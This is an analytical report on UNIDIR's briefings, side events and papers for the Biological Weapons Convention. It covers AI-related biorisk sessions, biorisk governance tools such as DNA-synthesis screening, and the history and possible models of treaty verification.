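When UNIDIR held its sessions, several leading AI companies had recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons, according to an industry safety report cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026) summarises an international assessment, released two days before UNIDIR's session, that found potential for misuse in 23 per cent of high-performing specialised biological AI tools. Rules that covered only general-purpose models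 would miss these specialised tools, so it made sense for UNIDIR to give each kind of AI its own session.

### The biotechnology industry

In August 2026 the events moved from online panels to the Palais des Nations. At the opening of the ninth session, the Working Group's Chair mentioned recent reports of AI designing viruses not seen before in nature. Two days later UNIDIR held a panel on the biotechnology industry, without the ISU and outside the series of technical briefs.

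UNIDIR's *The evolution of biotech industry in the post-pandemic era* (2026) explains that know-how, specialised services and data have become more important to the industry since the pandemic, alongside physical equipment and materials. Export controls and inspections are easier to apply to shipments than to expertise, so UNIDIR wanted governments and companies to discuss safeguards that are technically feasible and proportionate to real security concerns.

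UNODA lists Miriam Monge of the equipment supplier Sartorius, who represented the industry group BioPhorum; Peter Babigumira of Uganda's health ministry; Julia Wind-Falk, a biotechnology engineer and UNIDIR fellow; and José Garza Martinez of CEPI, which funds vaccine development. The mix of supplier, government and funder was useful, but UNIDIR's September account of its August events omits this panel, so the public record shows what the organisers planned but doesn't include what the companies said they would accept.

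### Five tools for implementation

The panel on 21 August is much better documented. UNIDIR's *Applied science and technology tools for prevention, risk assessment and biorisk governance* (2026) names five speakers, one for each project below, and the moderator, Kristoffer Burck of UNODA. UNODA's listing also includes Revill.

| Tool or project | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool, World Health Organization (WHO) | Information from a government or institution about its own controls | A risk score and priority actions |
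| Pathway analysis, VERTIC and King's College London | Hypothetical biological weapons scenarios | Observable signs, and the monitoring measures that might detect them |
| Risk Index Observatory, RAND | AI-enabled biological tools, such as protein-design algorithms | A rating on a graded risk scale |
| VERIBIO, two universities in Hamburg | Data from an industrial bioprocess | An alert if a bacterial strain differs from the expected one |
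| Common Mechanism and Global DNA Synthesis Map, IBBIS | Orders for synthetic DNA | Matches with risky sequences |

The WHO tool turns the organisation's 2022 guidance on responsible life science into a step-by-step questionnaire. Its score is only as accurate as the answers given. That is a small problem if a health ministry uses the tool privately to find weaknesses, but a bigger one if governments start showing each other their scores as evidence of good behaviour.

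VERTIC and King's College London adapted a method from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which maps the routes a state could take to a nuclear weapon so that inspectors know where to look. They mapped hypothetical biological programmes in the same way and asked what outsiders might observe at each stage. UNIDIR reports that they found practical gaps in the Convention's existing confidence-building measures when they tested them against these scenarios. The findings give delegations something more specific to discuss than whether verification is possible in principle, but they depend on whether the analysts chose realistic scenarios. The method is also likely to be less conclusive in biology, where so much equipment has ordinary uses that an observer may see an activity without learning its purpose.

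RAND's index is meant to identify high-risk AI tools early without broadly restricting responsible research. A single scale is convenient for officials, but each rating depends on a judgment of how much the tool would help a malicious user, and it may be out of date as soon as the developer releases a new version. Nobody will know how well the ratings work until independent experts have scored the same tools and compared results.

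VERIBIO is at an early stage. Its researchers are training an AI model to recognise the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in a factory, so that a deviation could indicate that someone has substituted a strain that produces a harmful agent. If the method works outside the laboratory, it could make monitoring more acceptable to industry, because companies would not have to reveal confidential details of their processes. The researchers have yet to show how often ordinary changes in production would cause false alarms, and even a correct alarm would only be a reason for inspectors to look more closely.

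IBBIS, an organisation that develops safeguards for biotechnology, offers DNA suppliers free, open-source software for screening orders across more than 50 regulatory frameworks. This is the most direct response to Teo's December recommendation. The software makes screening cheaper for small companies, but its effect depends on how many suppliers use it and whether their staff follow up on matches.

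UNIDIR presents such tools as a way forward while the Convention has no verification system. That description fits the WHO, RAND and IBBIS tools, but they mainly help governments and companies that already want to behave responsibly. The VERTIC and Hamburg projects deal with the harder case of a state that might be cheating, and both are still at the research stage. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, lists data integrity, human oversight and access among the issues affecting all uses of AI for the Convention. A panel of the tools' own developers and researchers was not the best place to test any of this. It would have benefited from including an official who had used one of the tools.

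### AI events run by others

Other organizations briefed BWC diplomats on AI before UNIDIR did. The InterAcademy Partnership made AI the subject of its trial advisory body in 2024, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative scheduled a side event on AI and biology for August 2025 (NTI, 2025). The listed speakers included Tse, who spoke for UNIDIR six months later.

A briefing by the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance on 20 August 2026 offers the clearest contrast with UNIDIR's frontier AI session. The panel included Sam Arnett of OpenAI, Justin Taylor of Anthropic, Xu Jia of Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The briefing was meant to explain what current systems can and cannot do, and what the evidence does not yet support. Developers know most about their own models' test results, but they also have a commercial interest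 in how governments respond. Inglesby was the only outside expert on the panel, and 45 minutes is a short time to question three laboratories.

UNODA and AI Safety Asia had scheduled a simulation called Outbreak Unknown for three days earlier. Diplomats, who needed no technical background, would work in teams on a health emergency involving AI and then relate it to BWC debates. An exercise like this conveys less information than a lecture, but participants have to make decisions and deal with colleagues who disagree. The listed speakers included Clarissa Rios Rojas of the ISU, who had also moderated UNIDIR's sessions on design tools and frontier AI.

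The United States used its events to promote AI as a way to strengthen the treaty. Its December 2025 event was about President Trump's proposal on AI and verification, many aspects of which remained unresolved, according to CBW Events. The flyer for the event, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a keynote by Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno and listed "What exactly is AI?" as its first question. The State Department planned a panel of industry experts for February 2026, a week after UNIDIR's frontier AI session. By August, the description of a joint event with Germany distinguished near-term uses of AI from those that would need more mature models and better data. Gunnar Jeremias of the University of Hamburg was due to speak there and on UNIDIR's tools panel two days later.

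UNIDIR's online panels were more international than most discussions of AI policy. Four of the 12 speakers worked at institutions in Africa or Asia, and Otim and Trajano both made access and training central to their recommendations. None of the 12 worked for a company that builds AI models or represented a national government. No speakers came from Latin American or Russian institutions, even though Russia is one of the states whose objections have slowed the Working Group. None of the six speakers who wrote recommendations questioned how much AI adds to the danger.

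## Verification, national implementation and training for officials

In the two decades after 2001, the treaty's members made almost no progress on how to detect states that might be violating it. Most of UNIDIR's verification events took place between 2022 and 2024, when governments were starting to discuss the subject again.

### The failed protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons programme, states parties set up a group of experts, known as VEREX, to study possible verification measures. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022) describe the group's work and the negotiations that followed in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* VEREX assessed 21 measures and concluded in 1993 that combinations of them would strengthen the Convention. A second body, the Ad Hoc Group, then spent 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001 trying to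 write a binding protocol. The last version of its negotiating text still had more than 1,200 pairs of square brackets around disputed wording.

In 2001 the group's chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text, which the United States rejected as ineffective. The US government also wanted to protect information about its biodefence work, and American drug and biotechnology companies feared the theft of commercial secrets. Other major powers shared some of these concerns. Most Western governments had already stopped saying "verification" and spoke of "confidence in compliance" instead.

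Many non-aligned states kept calling for the protocol talks to resume, so any proposal on compliance became an argument about the protocol. Some governments also distrusted smaller steps. In 2016 Iran blocked a fuller programme of meetings, saying it would make governments too comfortable without a binding agreement.

The United States reopened the subject of verification in 2021, when Bonnie Jenkins, an under secretary of state, proposed a working group on measures that could include ways to "enhance assurance of compliance". At the 2022 Review Conference the United States spoke positively of "verification measures" for the first time in many review conferences, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022), and several Western states that had been muted on the subject called for formal measures. UNIDIR's report appeared after the American proposal, so it did not prompt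 the renewed discussion, but it gave governments something to discuss other than the old protocol.

### Three strategies for 2022

The report grew out of a UNIDIR series on compliance with treaties on weapons of mass destruction, which included an expert workshop in January 2020 (UNIDIR (2023)). UNIDIR scheduled the launch for 14 June 2022, five months before the Review Conference. UNIDIR's *Back to the Future in Verification for the Biological Disarmament Regime?* lists Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, and Robin Geiss as opening speakers, followed by Revill, Richard Lennane and María Garzón Maceda.

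Lennane had taken part in the Ad Hoc Group as an Australian diplomat and later headed the ISU. John Borrie, the third author, had taken part for New Zealand. Both had seen the protocol fail, and they doubted that its 2001 text would have done much to build confidence in compliance. The paper proposed three strategies instead.

The first was a new VEREX, open to all states parties and drawing on scientists, industry and civil society. The original group had examined only whether a state was making or keeping biological weapons. A new one could also look for ways to establish what a particular laboratory or group was doing, whether a suspicious outbreak was natural, and where an agent used in an attack came from.

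The second was to agree in advance how a state should raise a suspicion and how others should respond. Revill and colleagues suggested starting with a political commitment to accept an investigation after an allegation. Within months, Russia used one of the existing channels, Article V, to call a consultative meeting on American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The meeting ended without consensus in September. Russia then took its allegations to the Security Council under Article VI, and the Council rejected its draft resolution. Clearer procedures might have made the facts easier to establish, but they could not have removed the veto or made the two sides trust each other.

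The third strategy was to build what the report calls a "compliance ecosystem": a larger ISU, a science mechanism, better declarations, closer ties with industry and more cooperation under Article X. This was partly a bargain, because delegations had generally understood since the 1990s that progress on verification would have to come with better access to technology for developing countries.

### Events around the Ninth Review Conference

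UNIDIR held an hour-long online briefing on 7 November 2022, opened by Leonardo Bencini, the incoming president of the review conference. UNIDIR's *Briefings in Preparation for the Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022) lists Lennane as speaking on verification and four others on science, cooperation, institutions and possible outcomes. According to UNIDIR, an event on gender equality in the BWC followed on 17 November.

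UNIDIR held at least two side events during the conference itself:

- On 9 December, an online panel covered open-source information, genomic surveillance and bioforensics, which means tracing a pathogen to its source. UNIDIR's *Technological Opportunities for Building Confidence in Compliance with the BWC* says that speakers would also explain the tools' limitations.
- On 14 December, a breakfast meeting dealt with SecBio, an online biosafety and biosecurity platform that France, Senegal and Togo had proposed. UNIDIR (2022) planned to present its own study of the platform's three parts: a searchable library, a learning module and a forum of experts.

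A UNIDIR speaker also joined an event on misconceptions about biological weapons, which VERTIC (2022) organised on 13 December. UNIDIR may have taken part in others, since CBW Events counted 21 side events in the first week but did not name them.

### What "verification" would mean

The Working Group set up by the conference was due to discuss verification in December 2023, and UNIDIR used the months before to prepare delegates. On 18 August, the last day of the group's second session, it held an informal discussion that began with a short presentation, followed by an open exchange on the concept of verification, its tools and the coming debate. UNIDIR's *Looking Forward to Measures on Compliance and Verification* (2023) describes this format but not what delegates said.

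An online briefing followed on 29 September. UNIDIR's *Briefing on Verification of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2023) describes it as the first in a series. A primer by Revill (2023), *Verifying the BWC*, accompanied the briefing. The philanthropic organisation Effective Giving funded the series, and the Chinese government gave additional support for the primer.

The primer's working definition of verification has three parts. It is a process of collecting and analysing data that all states parties have agreed on. The evidence will often fall short of proof "beyond reasonable doubt", so governments will have to make a political judgment. The process must also follow from explicit obligations in the treaty. Revill confined the paper to the ban on developing, producing and stockpiling weapons. The UN Secretary-General already has a separate mechanism for investigating their alleged use.

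This definition is honest about the part politics would play, but it also gives every state a veto over the design.

In December 2023 delegations were still asking basic questions, such as what they wanted to verify and who should do it. BWPP's *Working Group discussions on compliance and verification* (2023), another of Guthrie's reports, describes much of the debate as in "the early stages of conceptual thinking". Some delegations saw verification as a way for states to demonstrate their own compliance, others as a way to get assurance about their neighbours or to deter cheating. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, was more optimistic and thought the group had moved beyond the impasse over the protocol. Both accounts can be right, because delegations had stopped refusing to discuss verification but had not agreed what it meant.

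UNIDIR (2024) quoted the remark about early conceptual thinking when it introduced its next report, published for the December 2024 session. *The Focus and Function of BWC Verification* (Lele, Littlewood and colleagues, 2024) has contributions from four experts, including Anastasia Malygina, a Russian specialist at St Petersburg University, and Matthew Shearer, an American specialist at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The Russian and American governments agreed on very little at the time.

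### Tools and models

Revill and colleagues argued that many of the VEREX measures had become much more useful since the 1990s:

| Method | Early 1990s | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific publications | Scanning the literature | Searchable databases covering many journals |
| National laws | Collecting legislation | Online collections, including one linked to the Security Council |
| Trade and production | Official statistics | Public trade databases and ship tracking |
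| Commercial satellite images | Detail of about 5–10 metres | Detail of about 30 centimetres |

None of these can show what a laboratory is for. The Dutch delegation remarked in 1992 that nobody would find a building with a sign announcing a biological weapons centre, and a laboratory's purpose has since become harder to determine. Manufacturers can now use disposable equipment to switch a site quickly from one product to another, and a satellite image of the roof would look the same before and after the switch.

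Revill therefore suggested combining technical data with broader indicators, adapted from a 2013 British paper. Signs of compliance include effective national laws and prompt answers to other states' questions. Warning signs include secretive laboratories that publish nothing, covert purchases of equipment and a persistent failure to submit full yearly declarations. This last sign is weak evidence, because many states submit no declaration in a given year and most are probably short of staff rather than hiding weapons.

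*Possible Models of BWC Verification* (Revill, 2024) noted that past discussions had mostly assumed a system like the Chemical Weapons Convention's. Other designs might answer states' concerns better and cost less, depending on what states wanted verification to do. If the purpose is to let honest governments show that they are complying, declarations and invited visits may be enough. Deterring a government determined to cheat would require inspections it could not easily refuse. Because a cheaper system may do less, states would need to agree on the purpose before comparing costs.

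UNIDIR put these questions to delegates at a side event on 6 December 2024. The Working Group had spent the previous two days on compliance and verification and was due to return to them on 11 December. Revill and Shearer spoke alongside Alonso Martínez Ruiz, the Mexican diplomat who was helping to lead the official work on the subject as a Friend of the Chair. UNIDIR's *Options for BWC verification* (2024) lists three themes: the purpose of verification, possible models and the role of science. It links to a recording but has no written account of the discussion.

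### Objections and replies

In the December 2023 debate, one delegation specifically opposed routine inspection of industrial sites, while others supported it. No other tool drew specific opposition. The primer had already acknowledged that inspections must be intrusive enough to find violations without exposing legitimate security or commercial secrets. It cited a practice visit that Britain and Brazil held in the 1990s, and mentioned the idea of also using visits to discuss cooperation under Article X. Such discussions give a host government a reason to welcome inspectors, but offer much less to a company with a valuable production method.

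Negotiators in the 1990s expected to spend $30 million a year, or about $53 million in 2023 prices, on an organisation with around 250 staff to carry out about 100 visits and inspections annually. That is roughly 25 times what the BWC's meetings and secretariat cost in 2023. This is not unusual for arms control, since the OPCW budgeted $32.4 million for verification and inspections alone that year. But BWC members have argued over much smaller amounts, which helps explain UNIDIR's interest in other models.

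Delegations stressed that they could not copy methods from nuclear or chemical treaties, and UNIDIR takes the same view in its papers. Nuclear inspectors can measure how much material a plant holds and look for a shortfall, but microorganisms multiply, so a tiny undeclared sample can become a large stock. UNIDIR proposes using several methods in layers. This makes cheating riskier, though it would also produce more ambiguous findings for governments to argue about.

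UNIDIR had promoted open-source information since 2022, but some delegations were still uneasy about it in August 2025. CBW Events' *Compliance and verification* (2025) notes that speakers did not distinguish between types of source, although "open source" is a very broad term. The primer says that states should validate a technology and agree procedures before relying on it. This is a reasonable response to the delegations' unease, but nobody has yet worked out those procedures for the BWC.

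States also disagreed about whether verification should cover only prohibitions such as Article I or also include Article X. The primer did not help much here, because it had left Article X out.

According to CBW Events, the Working Group's Chair had explained the draft recommendations at a UNIDIR webinar a week before that session, calling them a tool rather than an outcome in themselves. During the session many delegations supported a new open-ended group on verification, which could meet for 20 days a year. The ISU first estimated that it would cost about $600,000, or 30 per cent of the Convention's annual budget. The proposal resembles the new VEREX suggested in UNIDIR's 2022 report, but Canada and the Netherlands had also proposed an expert group that year, and in December 2023 delegations had shown little interest in repeating the whole of VEREX. Some states wanted the new group to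 decide everything by consensus, while others objected that consensus was turning into a veto.

### Peer review and national laws

Some states have tried voluntary peer review, in which a government lets others examine how it carries out the Convention. The results of Kyrgyzstan's exercise, for example, featured at an EU-supported event during the 2022 Review Conference, according to ISM's *The Ninth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (2022).

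UNIDIR and UNODA worked together on a study of the voluntary transparency exercises held since 2011, and UNIDIR arranged a side event on 20 August 2024 to present it. The author, María Espona, was to cover how the exercises had evolved, their benefits and limits, and the lessons states had drawn. UNIDIR's *Launch of a Study of Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024) does not give her conclusions, but it says that peer review is no substitute for verification or for yearly declarations.

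Some delegations at the Review Conference called voluntary measures a distraction from comprehensive verification. This criticism has some merit, since a state with a weapons programme is unlikely to volunteer and, if it does, will choose what visitors see. Peer review may still reveal honest mistakes and give officials practice at receiving visitors. In August 2025, several delegations suggested new practice visits for much the same reasons.

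Three days after the peer review event, UNIDIR and VERTIC marked the first anniversary of their database of national measures. Officials can use it to see how other countries have put the Convention into law, which is useful to a ministry drafting its first biosecurity bill. The database also provides, in effect, what VEREX called surveillance of legislation. However, the existence of a law is little evidence that it is enforced, and an entry may be empty because a country's parliament is slow to pass legislation.

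UNIDIR's *Taking Stock of Biological Weapons Convention National Implementation* (2024) says the event covered trends, challenges and opportunities, but lists no findings from the database. The clearest published result is still that few states have cyberbiosecurity measures.

### Longer formats

On 4–5 July 2023, UNIDIR, UNODA and the WHO held a conference in Geneva on biological risks and disarmament. More than 80 people from 30 countries attended and another 334 joined online, according to Feakes, Garzon Maceda and colleagues in *2023 Biorisks, Biosecurity and Biological Disarmament Conference Report*.

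The seven panels covered new science, national implementation, oversight of research that could be misused, prospects for the Working Group, disease outbreaks, international cooperation and verification. The outbreak panel was among those that included more than talks. It worked through a scenario in which a fictional disease jumped from animals to people in 2026 and spread to two more countries, with six questions on how to detect, track and report it.

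The panel on national implementation gave practical reasons why laws lag behind the treaty. The officials responsible have many other duties, passing a law requires several ministries to cooperate, and governments tend to know more about laboratory accidents than about deliberate misuse. Panellists recommended that countries start by checking which laws they lack.

The speakers on verification were Revill, Melanie Reddiar of South Africa's non-proliferation council, Ryan Teo and the independent expert Jez Littlewood. They discussed a working definition, and Revill's primer credits the panel with informing it. One panellist said that verification depends on cooperation even with better technology, so states need to decide what to do when a government refuses to cooperate.

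The diplomats' panel was cautiously hopeful. It saw the treaty's anniversaries in 2025 as a chance for early agreement on the science and cooperation mechanisms, but states did not reach agreement that year.

The conference also gave younger specialists a role. José Garza Martínez, then a fellow of UNODA's Youth for Biosecurity programme, was a rapporteur for the verification panel, and three years later he was on the programme of UNIDIR's industry panel for CEPI. One career is little evidence about a programme, but BWC diplomacy lacks this kind of continuity when governments keep moving officials to new posts.

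UNIDIR tried to address that turnover more directly with an advanced education programme for government officials and experts. It launched the programme with Diplo, which trains diplomats, and the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique, a French think tank, at a 45-minute side event on 21 August 2024. UNIDIR's *Strengthening Biological Weapons Convention Participation Through Education* (2024) says the course would give participants the knowledge and skills to take an active part in BWC diplomacy, and that the organisers wanted a balance of regions and genders among the fellows. The launch page does not name the fellows or describe their work, so it does not show whether the course helped anyone negotiate.

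There is no record of UNIDIR holding its own regional consultations on the Convention. UNIDIR lists its November 2022 seminar with the West African bloc ECOWAS under conventional weapons.
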